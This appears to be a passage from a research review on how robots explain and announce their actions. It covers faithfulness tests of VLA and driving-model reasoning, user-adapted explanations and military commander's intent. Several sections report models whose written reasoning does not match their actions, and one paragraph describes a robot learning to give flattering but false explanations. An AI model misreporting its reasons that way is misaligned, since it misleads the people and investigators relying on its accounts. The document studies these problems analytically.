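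A more restrictive option is for engineers to write the sentences in advance. In 2024, LeMasurier and colleagues compared such templated explanations with ones from a language model, for a robot controlled by a behaviour tree. The tree fixes the possible sequences of actions, so a program can use the node that failed to fill in a template like "I could not do X because check Y failed". A template cannot make up details, such as a crowd that wasn't there, but it also cannot answer a question that nobody foresaw, and it will repeat an engineer's mistake every time. A language model can adapt its answer to the question, but somebody has to check that it hasn't made anything up.

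### HEXAR

HEXAR, the system Love and colleagues built for modular robots, uses both options and chooses between them. Each module has its own explainer. The speech module's explainer deals with only one fault, running out of time before the end of a sentence, and uses a fixed template for it. For navigation, a language model reads the logs after a filter has removed repetitive and irrelevant lines. The explainer for asking a person for help adapts the causal method for behaviour trees, because that skill has several stages.

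When a question arrives, a selector checks the last plan and the status of each skill in it. If the plan was invalid or a skill failed, the selector automatically picks the explainer for that part. Otherwise a language model picks the explainer that best fits the question. The selector also gives the explainer the task, the list of skills with their statuses and the time window to search, so it doesn't have to go through the whole day's logs.

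The researchers tested this on a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, in a studio apartment. They set up 20 situations, most of them failures, by placing obstacles, changing settings or inserting faulty plans. They recorded three versions of the task in each situation, for a total of 60 runs. Each method had to answer three questions about each run, ranging from "What happened?" to "Why did it take you so long?", and so produced 180 explanations. One rival method gave all the logs to a single language model, much as Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues proposed. The other ran all of HEXAR's explainers and had a language model merge their answers. Because the researchers had caused the problems, they knew the true reasons, which makes this a fairly direct test of faithfulness.

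| Method | Names the true cause | Includes something false | Names the cause and nothing false | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.73 s |
| All explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.05 s |
| One language model with all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.86 s |

The merged answers show that more information can make an explanation less faithful. In one run, the robot could not move because it was plugged into its charger. HEXAR gave only that reason. The merged answer also gave it, but falsely added that the plan had been wrong because it skipped the kitchen. The merged answer would probably sound more thorough to a listener.

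HEXAR chose the right explainer in 179 of the 180 cases, but the test covered only causes that its designers had anticipated. They derived the situations by matching known types of problem to the robot's modules, and the language model that explains navigation had a list of examples of what can go wrong. None of the situations involved glare on the floor that looks like a trolley. The rule of going straight to whatever failed could also produce the wrong explanation. If the delivery robot turned left and later failed to call the lift, a nurse who asked about the turn might hear about the lift.

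Three of the paper's authors rated the explanations without knowing which method had produced each one. The single language model did about as well as HEXAR on navigation and planning, and fell behind mainly on the skill of asking for help. All the methods used phi4, a model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, so a stronger model might close some of the gap.

### Text that a VLA writes before it acts

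A plain VLA leaves no logs of this kind. A reasoning VLA first writes a text about the scene and what to do next, then produces movements from the image, the instruction and that text. Zawalski and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as embodied chain-of-thought, hoping that people could read the robot's reasoning and correct it. In their work, correcting the text once per attempt raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%, according to *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026).

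Such a text may not give the robot's true reasons, even though it exists before the movement and feeds into it. The image also feeds into the movement, so the network may pick its action from the image alone while the text sensibly describes the same image. The text and the action would then agree without one causing the other. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes faithful reasoning, which reflects how the robot actually selects its action, from functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance but is not necessarily faithful.

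The risk of misleading a reader is smaller if the robot executes what it writes. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) mention in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* that Google's Gemini Robotics can control a robot by generating code. A comment in such code could still mislead, but the commands determine how the arm moves.

### Changing the text to see whether the action changes

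The most direct test is to change only the text. If a driving model's text changes from "keep lane" to "turn right", a faithful model should turn right, even though the image still suggests going straight.

Nguyen and colleagues did this with driving models in a simulator. One of them, ORION, looked very trustworthy at first, because its stated intention to speed up, hold its speed or slow down matched what the car did in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. The researchers then took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. It shortened the predicted path in 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect (81.4% and 0.43 metres), and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened the path by 0.85 metres. The text therefore influenced the car, but not through its meaning, and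 a passenger who read it would have learned nothing about why the car braked.

Alpamayo 1.5, another driving model, looked less faithful. In one situation, its text and its action agreed only 13% of the time. Part of this apparent mismatch came from timing, since the model braked early and was still producing text about braking when the car was already crawling. But inserted text did affect its driving. When the researchers inserted text about a car ahead on an empty road, the vehicle was 20.1 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. Text about accelerating made the predicted path longer. Nguyen and colleagues caution that Alpamayo learned from real footage, so the simulator's images probably weakened its vision and exaggerated the influence of the text.

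In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found that Alpamayo 1.5 acts on the reasoning it writes. In one scene, its text gave the green light for straight-ahead traffic as a reason it could accelerate, although the car was about to turn left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. With a corrected text, the car slowed down. The researchers trained a second model to detect errors while the text was being written and steer it towards a correct ending. The share of correct texts rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and the collision rate on the 300 hardest drives fell from 15.3% to 10.7%.

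The evidence on robot arms conflicts, even for a single model. Trinh and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA on ten simulated tabletop tasks by renaming objects in the instruction, in the reasoning text or in both. For example, "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box".

| Instruction | Reasoning text | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
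| Correct | Objects renamed | 76.5% |
| Objects renamed | Written from the renamed instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects renamed | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows differ only in the text, so the text clearly affects success. But a correct text recovered only a little over half of the lost success. Before the run, Trinh and colleagues had predicted that success would end up 5 to 15 percentage points below the normal rate, and it was 38 points below. The instruction seems to have considerable influence that does not pass through the text, although some of the shortfall may come from giving the network two texts that contradict each other.

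Karnik and colleagues found no sign that the content of the text generated by DeepThinkVLA, a robot-control model, affected how often it succeeded. They reversed the text's claims about what the gripper was holding, which object was which, where things were and what to do next. They also replaced the text with gibberish or removed it. Over 100 simulated attempts, success was 86% with the model's own text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. The changes altered the gripper commands in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the edited stretches, but not in the direction that would match the new text.

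The choice of tasks probably explains part of the disagreement. In the ten tasks of the main experiment by Trinh and colleagues, the objects on the table are always the same, and only language determines what to do with them. In three other sets of tasks, where less depends on language, renaming objects in the text lowered scores by only 3 to 6 points, a drop that could easily go undetected in 100 attempts. Renaming every object is also a different edit from reversing a claim. A cautious reading is that DeepThinkVLA sometimes uses its text to identify which object to act on and makes little use of the rest of the text.

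DeepThinkVLA's stated intentions were a poor guide to what its gripper did next. Karnik and colleagues took every text it generated that announced a grasp or release and measured the gripper during the next ten movements. The gripper moved in the announced direction in 9.0% of cases, in the opposite direction in 14.9%, and not noticeably in 76.1%. Some of the cases without noticeable movement may have occurred because ten movements were not enough to reach the object, but this is less likely to explain the movements in the opposite direction. After texts announcing a release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened. A person who relied on these announcements to decide when to reach for an object would be worse off than without them.

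Training does not reliably make a robot's actions depend on its stated reasoning. Alpamayo 1.5, which had extra training to align its text with its actions, responded three to five times more strongly to inserted text than an earlier version without that training. But DeepThinkVLA's training was also meant to make its actions depend on its reasoning, and the problem remained.

### Changing the scene to see whether the text follows

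The text a robot generates can control its actions and still have little to do with what is in front of it. On a suburban route in the simulator, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there and got stuck in all four attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the text with one about accelerating, it finished the route every time. The original text was apparently a faithful account of why the car had stopped, even though the obstacles were imaginary.

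Testing whether a model's stated reasons guide its driving requires changing the scene. Foutter and colleagues took 66 driving scenes from Germany and used an image generator to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists. They counted how often a model's text gave an appropriate response, how often its path was appropriate, and how often the path was appropriate because of the hazard identified in the text.

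| Model | Text responds | Path responds | Both, for the same reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |
| Model trained for accurate paths | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Model also trained for consistency | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |

In one scene with a cyclist, the model trained for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down and then sped up. Foutter and colleagues trained the model in the last row by rewarding it when the scene, justification, decision and path were consistent. They report a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo, but the test had 66 scenes, so the difference is about two scenes. The models had never seen generated images, so the low scores may overstate how badly they would react to a real fire. Foutter and colleagues also acknowledge that consistent text doesn't prove faithfulness, because the model could still compute its path some other way and write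 a matching explanation.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) extends this kind of test. It labels each visible object by whether it affects the car's current behaviour, could affect it, or is merely eye-catching. It then changes the scene and checks both the model's written answers and its planned path. A model that cites the most conspicuous object in every explanation should do badly.

### Reading the network instead of its text

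Researchers can also examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes between the image and the movement, instead of the text. Häon and colleagues looked for parts of a VLA's network associated with words such as "slow", "fast" and "up", then fixed the activations of those parts at a chosen value and observed the robot arm. In simulation, boosting "fast" made the arm move 28% farther on average than boosting "slow", even though the network's training included no explanation of what its movements meant. The effect varied a lot in size and almost disappeared in some settings.

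Finding a concept in a network does not show that the network acts on it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) decoded from the activations, with over 99% accuracy, how the model had linked language to the scene, and located the problem later, in the part that produces the action. The robot may therefore represent the right object and still reach for the wrong one. Testing whether a concept affects the robot's actions requires intervention here too. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, to find where two recent VLAs process changes in wording.

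In principle, an engineer could test the nurse's explanation in this way by looking for whatever represents crowding in the network, suppressing it, and seeing whether the robot still turns left. But speed and height are much simpler than crowding, and a hospital would need the answer while the nurse was still there.

### When there is no longer-term plan to report

Suppose the delivery robot runs on a plain VLA, and the nurse asks whether it will take the lift. The network has the instruction to deliver the samples, the current camera image and the next short sequence of movements. After the robot makes those movements, the network uses a new camera image to generate the next sequence. It may not have selected either the lift or the ramp, in which case no statement about the lift can faithfully report its intent. Training may have given it stable habits, and researchers may one day find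 something like a plan in its activations, but we can't assume it has one.

A text written before each run of movements is not necessarily a useful announcement of what a robot will do. DeepThinkVLA writes a new text every ten steps, and Nguyen and colleagues saw Alpamayo's text switch between turning left and turning right from one step to the next. Each of those statements might match the movement that follows it and still be useless as an announcement, because the next one could contradict it. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model whose text lists the whole plan, what it has already done and what comes next. The model receives its previous text as an input when it updates the plan.

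One reply is that the nurse needs only a forecast, not a report of an inner plan. If the robot has taken the lift on 95 of its last 100 trips from this ward, "I will probably take the lift" is useful whether or not anything in the network corresponds to it. Engineers can check such forecasts by counting how often they come true, without looking inside the network.

The robot could also make a prediction for its current situation by simulating its own policy. Wu and colleagues do this in a tabletop simulator. After the model writes its next step, their program generates ten candidate movement sequences and simulates the outcome of each. A vision-language model compares the outcomes with the written step, and the robot carries out the first sequence whose outcome matches. This raised success on new combinations of familiar tasks by up to 15% over earlier methods. The predictions are nearly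 perfect in simulation, but a hospital robot would need a model of how visitors and lift doors behave.

Besides predicting, the program of Wu and colleagues rejects movements that don't match the text. This makes the statement less like a forecast and more like a commitment, which the visitor in the corridor needs before he steps aside. But the statement still doesn't provide a reason, because a robot may do exactly what it announced for reasons that its text doesn't mention.

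The wording of a prediction therefore has to match the evidence behind it. A record of past trips is enough to support "I usually take the lift from here". But "I am going to take the lift because it is faster" implies that the robot has made a decision and has a reason for it, and a plain vision-language-action (VLA) model may have neither. A language model can produce either sentence just as easily, so the designers have to decide which ones the robot may use.

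## How the need for explanation changes with the person and the setting

A robot can have good evidence for an explanation and still give it to the wrong person or at the wrong moment. "Staff have closed the short corridor" is a faithful reason for the delivery robot's left turn. It helps the nurse who sent the samples, but not someone running towards the robot with a resuscitation trolley.

The explanation a person needs from a robot depends mostly on who they are, what they are doing, how much time they have, and how serious an error would be. Relevant differences between people include how well they know the robot, as well as their sight, hearing, language and memory. Errors include both mistakes by the robot and misunderstandings by the person.

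| | Visitor | Nurse in an emergency | Patient with dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who they are | Has never seen the robot | Has worked beside it for a year | May not remember meeting it, or know what it is |
| What they are doing | Walking to a ward | Rushing equipment to a patient who has collapsed | Looking for his room |
| Time | A second or two | None to spare | Plenty, but he can take in only a little at once |
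| Cost of an error | A collision | Delayed treatment | A fall, or a bad fright |
| What would help | A signal for the side it will pass on | A clear corridor | A robot that stops, says one short sentence and alerts staff |

A nurse's need for explanation can change within an hour. Before an emergency, she might want to know why a hospital robot was late with her samples. During it, she wants the robot out of the way, and any sentence longer than "moving left" is a distraction. Afterwards, she may want a full account of why the robot was standing in front of the lift when she came through, because the same thing could happen again. Only her task, the time she has and the stakes have changed. A designer who assigns each group of people a fixed level of detail, as the draft standard described by Winfield and colleagues does, will miss these changes.

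Model reconciliation assumes that a person will remember the robot's correction of a belief, but the patient may ask the same question again two minutes later. Hearing the same answer each time might reassure him, though it would irritate the nurse. The explanation that matters most for his safety may also have to go to someone else, such as a nurse who can walk him back to his room.

### What people ask a household robot

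Wachowiak and colleagues showed 100 people, recruited online, a selection from 22 scenes with household robots to find out what questions robots should be able to answer. Fifteen were videos, averaging about 35 seconds, in which a robot did a task such as folding clothes or cooking shrimp. The other seven were written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. After each scene, participants wrote down questions for the robot and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that a robot could answer them.

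The researchers sorted the 1,893 questions into 12 categories. The most common questions (21.4%) were about details of what the robot had done, such as the temperature at which it cooked the food. Others were about what else the robot could do (12.6%) and how well the task had gone (10.7%). Why-questions, the focus of most research on explanation, made up 9.8%. In 28% of these, the participant named an alternative, as in "Why did you decide to pick an orange and not any other fruit?" The order changes when the categories are ranked by importance, as these seven show.

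| Category | Example | Share of questions | Mean importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential issues | What happens if you drop a piece of clothing? | 6.1% | 4.01 |
| How the robot knew | How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes? | 6.4% | 3.95 |
| Assessment of the task | Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat? | 10.7% | 3.86 |
| Abilities | Can you do that faster? | 12.6% | 3.64 |
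| Time | How long did it take you to tidy the room? | 6.5% | 3.63 |
| Why | Why did you put the eggs in the fridge? | 9.8% | 3.58 |
| Mental state | Did you enjoy the task? | 6.2% | 3.53 |

Participants cared most about how a robot would deal with difficulties and make sure it was acting correctly. Why-questions came second from last. But the highest and lowest average ratings were less than half a point apart, and participants were rating questions they had just thought of themselves. Most of the scenes also showed a robot doing its job properly. The average for why-questions combines questions asked mostly out of curiosity, such as why the robot put the eggs in the fridge, with questions whose answers might matter much more, such as "Why did you bump into the bed?"

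Only 4.3% of the questions were about future action, and most of those were about which chores still needed doing or whether the robot needed help. Of the 1,893 questions, 29 (about 1.5%) asked what the robot would do next. This is weak evidence that people don't care about a robot's intent. The videos mostly showed a task through to its end, the written reports listed completed chores, and no participant was standing in a robot's path. The instructions also asked for questions that would make the robot "explain itself and its behavior", and a visitor who has to get past a robot doesn't compose questions about it. The category that people rated most important is also largely about the future. Seventy-seven questions asked what the robot would do if something went wrong, which is a request for a conditional plan.

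The answers varied with two of the four context variables. Among the 76 participants with little experience of robots, 23.3% of questions were about details of the task, compared with 15.7% among the 24 more experienced ones. The less experienced participants also asked more about the surroundings (9.8% against 3.1%), while the experienced ones asked more about potential problems and how the robot made decisions. What people were doing seems to matter even more. Details of the task accounted for 36% of the questions about written reports but only 16% of those about videos, presumably because people who had watched the robot already knew the details. A nurse returning from her break would similarly lack details that a porter working beside the robot had seen.

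Culture may matter too. Wachowiak and colleagues cite work by Kopecka, who found that the UK and South Korea differ in who prefers explanations that cite goals and who prefers ones that cite beliefs. The dataset comes mostly from Western and English-speaking countries. It also captures only first impressions, since nobody saw the same robot do the same task twice. Somebody who has lived with a robot for a year probably no longer asks what it can do, but may well ask why it is behaving differently today.

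### When people want an explanation

In 2024, Wachowiak and colleagues turned from what people ask to when they want an explanation. They report that demands for an explanation often follow an unexpected event or a breakdown in the interaction, for example when the robot makes an error, is uncertain or acts in a way that looks suboptimal. This fits the survey by Wang and colleagues, in which surprise made people more likely to want an explanation.

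A robot's software can register some errors and much of its own uncertainty, but whether behaviour looks suboptimal depends on who is watching. When the robot turns left, a nurse who knows that the other corridor is shorter is puzzled, while a visitor who does not know which is shorter sees nothing odd. For a patient with dementia, the unexpected event may be the robot's presence in the corridor.

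People who want an explanation do not always ask for one. Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, planned to test a robot that gave reasons only on request, but most participants in a pilot never asked it anything. Asking takes effort because, by the researchers' count, a person has to work out what information is missing, form a request, send it, watch for the reply and process it. If the robot gives the information unprompted, only the last two steps remain. This helps people most when they are short of time, but that is also when they are least able to deal with a stream of unnecessary messages.

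### Search and rescue against the clock

Chiou and colleagues tested this trade-off in a simulated search of a collapsed building in the computer game Minecraft. The 60 participants, mostly students, each worked with a "robot" that was really a trained researcher in the next room. The robot searched the building while the participant watched its video feed and marked victims, blocked passages and new openings on a paper map. Each of the two missions lasted 20 minutes and contained eight obstacles or openings that made the robot leave its agreed route. In the second mission, some victims died if nobody reached them within ten minutes.

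In one group, the robot explained every departure from the plan without being asked. In two others, it explained only on request, and one of these groups had practised asking it questions beforehand. In the fourth, it gave no explanations but still reported which room it was going to next and what it had found.

These strategies made no significant difference to the number of victims correctly recorded, the accuracy of the map or the participants' workload. Participants who had practised asking questions asked more of them, but mostly about the robot's location, and their maps were no better. Maps were more accurate in the group whose robot always explained than in the group that had practised asking (p = 0.020), but this was one of six pairwise comparisons made after an overall test found no significant difference.

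Chiou and colleagues conclude that a moderate level of explanation works best, based on regression models that relate each team's results to how many why-questions the robot answered. If the coefficients apply to raw counts, the best number is about one answer per mission. The models can't show that the answers caused the better results. The count of answers also excludes explanations that the robot volunteered, which went into a separate total for unrequested information. In the model that predicts how many victims were found, the coefficients for that total have the opposite signs, which doesn't fit the idea that a moderate amount is best.

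The task may have required little explanation, because participants could often see on the video that the robot was driving round rubble that blocked its way. The researchers suggest that explanations may matter more when the person's goals and the robot's could differ.

In Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman's *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (2022), participants could not watch the robot on video, so its messages mattered more. Seventy-two people each searched a simplified map for eight victims with a software robot, RescueBot, and had ten minutes to bring them to safety in a set order. Each person did the task twice, first or second in an independent version where the person and the robot had four victims each. In the interdependent version, they shared all eight, and the robot needed help because it could not carry critically injured adults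 or tell injured boys from girls.

RescueBot had four ways of communicating, each tested on 18 people. The silent robot sent messages only when it needed help. The transparent one also reported its actions and findings, for example "Moving to" a certain area. The explainable one added reasons, for example that it was looking for a particular victim there and that this was the closest area nobody had searched. The adaptive one gave most reasons only once, and sent only the most important messages in the last five minutes. The researchers paused each task twice and asked participants eight questions about what the robot was doing and had found.

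| Robot | Correct answers, independent task | Correct answers, interdependent task | Workload (0–100), independent task | Workload (0–100), interdependent task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% | 39 | 45 |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% | 35 | 39 |
| Explainable | 47% | 71% | 30 | 37 |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% | 34 | 37 |

When the person and the robot worked independently, any robot that reported its actions left people much better informed than the silent one. In the interdependent task, only the explainable robot did significantly better than the silent one. But the adaptive robot came within two percentage points of the explainable one, so this result is no reason to prefer giving every reason every time. The silent robot probably improved in this task partly because two of the eight questions were about what the robot could not do, which even the silent robot revealed when it asked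 for help.

People were also more willing to let the robot rescue a victim they had found if it gave reasons. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that this may be because of one message, in which the robot said it was going to an area to pick up a particular victim. They class the purpose as an explanation, but it equally states the robot's intent at the level of its goal. If the robot adds "to pick up the boy" to "Moving to area 3", a teammate knows she can do something else and doesn't have to guess why it is going there. The adaptive robot always included the purpose in these messages, however often it had already given it.

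The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the Minecraft robot that never explained itself still announced the next room, which made it more like the transparent RescueBot than the silent one. In both studies, the benefit of adding reasons to such reports was small or uncertain, and neither found a significant effect of communication style on the team's results. These findings modestly support telling the nurse with the resuscitation trolley where the robot is going and leaving the reason until later.

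### When the decision is about people's lives

More recent work from Delft studies settings where an error can kill someone. In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) developed simulated tasks with the Rotterdam fire brigade, which uses a firefighting robot. Participants supervised two software robots in turn as each searched burning offices for victims. Some decisions had moral weight, such as whether to send firefighters into a building that might collapse.

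Each robot estimated how morally sensitive a decision was, on a scale from 0 to 6, and used the estimate to decide whether to make the decision itself or hand it to the person. The estimates came from a survey in which 54 people rated situations that varied in features firefighters considered important. For sending in firefighters to rescue a badly injured victim, the formula was

moral sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until collapse − 1.91 (if the temperature is below the safety threshold) − 0.48 (if the victim is near the source of the fire)

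With 40 minutes left, a high temperature and a victim far from the source, the result is 4.47. The robot that handed over every decision above 3.5 would therefore ask the person, while the one that handed over only those above 5.0 would decide for itself. The person could override either choice.

In Verhagen's study, all 72 participants received basic information about the situation, the options and who would decide. For one group, the robot also showed how much each feature contributed to its estimate. For another, it showed the possible good and bad consequences of both options. People overrode the more autonomous robot more often than the less autonomous one. Verhagen concludes that people prefer to be more involved, and that they take on more moral responsibility when the robot explains possible consequences.

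The feature contributions are the more conventional explanation, because they show why the robot passed the decision to a person. The consequences are what the person should consider before making it. When an error is costly and the choice is still open, a person may find information about the choice more useful than information about the robot's reasoning. In the experiment, the researchers knew the tasks and had written the consequences in advance. A robot in a real fire would have to predict them, and confidently presenting wrong consequences could do more harm than presenting none.

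The thesis also presents TEAMS, a system for a real firefighting robot. Firefighters usually steer such robots by camera, which is difficult in smoke. TEAMS lets the robot drive itself to a series of intermediate destinations, and proposes and explains each one to the operator, who can object. Verhagen thinks the system still needs better software, further refinement with users and training for its operators.

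### Remembering what each person knows

RescueBot's rule of giving most reasons only once is a simple form of adaptation to the user. The system in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* extends the idea over weeks by keeping a memory for each person. After every explanation, a language model lists what the person should have learned from it, for example that obstacles can block the robot. When the person asks another question, the program proceeds as follows:

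1. A language model writes a full explanation from the robot's recent logs.
2. The program searches the person's memory for related items. If there are none, the person gets the full explanation.
3. For each item it finds, the program estimates the probability that the person still remembers it, using a forgetting curve: P = e^(−λt), where t is the time since the explanation and λ is how fast the person forgets.
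4. A second language model shortens the explanation. The more likely the person is to remember, and the more closely the item matches the explanation, the shorter the result.

If λ were 0.02 per day (an invented value), the nurse would have an 87% chance of remembering an explanation after a week and a 55% chance after a month. She might hear "There was an obstacle again" after a week and a longer explanation after a month.

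The researchers compared this two-stage design with two others that retrieve the memories first and write the personalised explanation in a single step. Only the two-stage design reliably shortened explanations when the person already knew something relevant and left them unchanged otherwise. The test used simulated conversations with a kitchen robot and a hospital robot, so it shows that the program adjusts the level of detail as intended, but not that people understand the shorter explanations.

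The memory records what the robot has said, which the person may not have taken in, so a nurse who was on the phone during the first explanation still gets a shorter second one. The program can use a different λ for different kinds of user, such as young and elderly adults, but the approach is doubtful for a patient with dementia. The language model has instructions to mention when the robot explained something if that was more than several weeks ago, and "As I told you last month" would be a poor thing to say to a patient who doesn't remember the conversation.

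### Objections to adapting explanations

The main reason to shorten explanations is to avoid information overload, which occurs when people receive more information than they can process in the time they have. Verhagen and colleagues found no sign of overload: participants' workload was no higher with the talkative robots than with the silent one, and was slightly lower on average. But the participants dealt with one robot, read short messages and had no other job to do. A nurse already has to attend to telephones, alarms and patients, so the result may not apply on a ward, and it is even less likely to apply to a soldier under fire.

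A robot can also reduce overload by separating the alert from the explanation. The hospital robot in the work on long-term interaction patrols a rehabilitation unit and sends an alert to all staff phones if, for instance, a patient is lying on the floor. Staff can then open an explanation if they want one. The robot does not need to know anything about the individual nurse, and everyone receives the urgent information first.

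Personalisation requires the robot to recognise people and keep records about them. The memory system's designers assume that a separate, privacy-aware program will identify the user, which leaves the hardest part of the privacy problem unsolved. A setting that makes the robot repeat itself for one patient can reveal to anyone who reads the file that he has dementia. A nurse's manager might be interested in a list of what she does and does not know about the robot. A visitor who walks past once gains almost nothing from a profile. For him, and perhaps for the patient too, the robot should adapt to the situation, such as how close he is and whether he has stopped, without storing who he is.

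A robot may also learn to tell people what they like to hear. If staff rate its explanations and "A trolley was in my way" scores better than "I mistook a reflection for a trolley," a system that learns from the ratings will start to give the first explanation even when the second is true. The two-stage design offers some protection, because the first language model takes the cause from the logs before the second adapts the explanation to the listener. The second model is instructed to preserve the core idea. It may not always do so, but engineers can compare its version with the full one. The nurse and the visitor can then receive different accounts of the same left turn, one that mentions the closed corridor and one that doesn't, as long as an accident investigator can trace both to the same log entry.

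## Intent in military teams of people and robots

In one US Army project, a robot had to go to the back door of a building and watch for people. The robot was slow, and the enemy ran past it along the side of the house, but it did not recognize that this mattered. The larger purpose was to report any enemy movement out of the back of the building, but the robot had only the narrower task. Holder (2017), in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, uses the episode to show the difference between following a command and understanding its purpose.

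A hospital robot that flashes a light before it turns is communicating its own intent to people. Holder, who wrote for the US Army Research Laboratory, mainly considers intent in the opposite direction, defining it as what the human wants the robot to do. How a soldier expresses that intent affects how much the robot needs to communicate in return. A soldier who tells a robot exactly which path to take already knows most of what it will do. But if the soldier gives it only a purpose, the robot chooses the means, and the people around it need to find out what it has chosen.

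### Commander's intent

Commander's intent is the part of a military order that states the purpose, key tasks and end state of an operation but leaves the means open. It helps subordinates adapt when plans go wrong and their commander isn't there to direct them. Suppose a company has orders to hold a bridge so that a convoy can cross before dawn. If shelling destroys the bridge, a company commander who knows the purpose can look for a ford. Knowing only the task, the commander would have to ask for new orders, which may be impossible if the radio has failed.

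The US Army calls this freedom disciplined initiative. According to Holder, an order includes the intent of the commander two levels up, and a good statement of intent is short enough for subordinates two levels down to remember. It must be detailed enough to guide them and general enough not to restrict them unnecessarily. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, point out that commander's intent differs from the dictionary meaning of intent, which includes a plan for reaching the objective. Soldiers can drop the plan if they find a better one, and may even change the objective.

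### Why a statement is not enough

People often misunderstand intent statements, even when they share the same training. Holder cites an analysis by Klein, who collected 97 of these statements in 1993. They ranged from 21 to 484 words, and many did not follow the doctrine on what they should contain.

In an exercise that Shattuck described in 2000, battalion commanders wrote orders that included their intent, and the company commanders under them based their own orders on these. A third party then prepared two situation reports. In one, a change prevented the company from completing its own mission but left the higher purpose achievable. In the other, the company had finished early, so its commander had to decide what to do next. The company commanders stated how they would respond, and the battalion commanders judged whether the responses matched their intent.

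They accepted 17 of the 32 responses, but six of those were poor matches on closer examination, which leaves 11 good ones. How long the two commanders had worked together made no significant difference. Some commanders disagreed about the meaning of basic terms such as "delay".

This is a strict test, because the battalion commander himself judged whether a response matched his intent. A mismatch could mean that the company commander misread the statement, or that the battalion commander had a particular response in mind but did not write it down. The response itself may not have been bad. A robot would have had the same words to work from, but much less background to interpret them.

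In 2007, Winner and colleagues compared statements of a commander's intent that prescribed specific actions with ones that set priorities, such as how to weigh risk against cost. People given the priorities agreed more on what the commander wanted and adapted better. Holder suggests that clear priorities and rules could also guide a robot, while keeping its human operator aware of how it will decide.

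This fits the way planning software works. A route planner weighs speed against crowding, and a military one could weigh speed against exposure. A soldier who says "staying hidden matters more than arriving on time" is in effect setting those weights, and the robot can apply them in situations that nobody foresaw. The result probably also holds when the robot tells soldiers its intent. If it says "I am putting concealment before speed" rather than just "I am taking the northern path", soldiers can better predict its next choice.

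Holder also draws on Bryant and colleagues' distinction between explicit intent, which appears in orders and procedures, and implicit intent, the expectations, beliefs and values that people acquire through shared experience. The less implicit intent a team shares, the more explicit intent it needs. Robots lack this shared experience, so soldiers have to tell them things that a comrade would already know, such as that a wounded colleague takes priority over a routine search. If this takes too long, the robot creates more work than it saves.

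In 2017, Holder did not expect robots to be able to use much implicit knowledge in the near future, and proposed coding the knowledge they needed as rules. Language models trained on a great deal of text about military life make that ability seem less remote. But Holder also asked whether an agent can learn from reading doctrine what people learn by living within it. A model that can describe the commander's priorities correctly may also fail to apply them, since a learned policy's actions may not match its stated reasoning.

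### Seven types of intent behaviour

Holder sorts the ways a robot might act on a person's intent into seven types, ordered roughly by how much the robot has to interpret and how much background knowledge it needs.

| Type | Example | What the robot has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic command | "Go to Waypoint 1 and watch" | The exact path |
| 2. Ambiguous reference | "Go behind the parked car" | Which car, and behind it from whose point of view |
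| 3. Performance condition | "Go there undetected" | Who could see it, and from where |
| 4. Determining tasks | "Search buildings in area A to identify threats" | What counts as a threat, where to look, and when to move on |
| 5. Adapting to change | The robot breaks off a search to help recover a casualty | That the situation has changed, and what now comes first |
| 6. Several people | Two soldiers make conflicting requests | Whose request is valid, and which has priority |
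| 7. No consistent human input | The robot has a mission-level role and a desired end state | Which of its possible tasks would help the mission most |

Holder argues that only types 4 and above test whether a robot can act on intent, because in the earlier types the robot is given its task and decides only how to do it. The robot at the back door had a type 1 command in a situation that called for type 5. Type 6 doesn't fit neatly into the order, since a robot that takes instructions from several people could also be doing what any of the other types involve.

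The list comes from a literature review and comments from practitioners. Holder presents it as a starting point for discussion and says that each type still needs testing in working systems. The list is more useful for identifying what a proposed robot would need to know than for measuring how intelligent the robot is. A robot that handles "undetected" well in a forest may fail at "behind the car" in a crowded street.

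Holder also asked members of the research programme what they meant by intent. Several thought of it as the details of how the robot should carry out an action, such as speed, location and urgency. One defined it as a person's or robot's commitment to reach a desired state. Holder replied that there is "no real commitment from a robot", only a task that it follows as well as it can.

That may be true of what happens inside the robot, but a soldier who crosses the street because the robot has announced that it will cover an alley still relies on that announcement, as the hospital visitor relies on a turn signal.

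### What carries over to the robot's own statements

Holder wrote the framework for people instructing robots, but it also suggests that robots with more freedom need to communicate more. After a type 1 command, a short confirmation may be enough, because the soldier chose the destination. A type 7 robot chooses its own task, so its teammates cannot know even roughly what it is doing unless it tells them.

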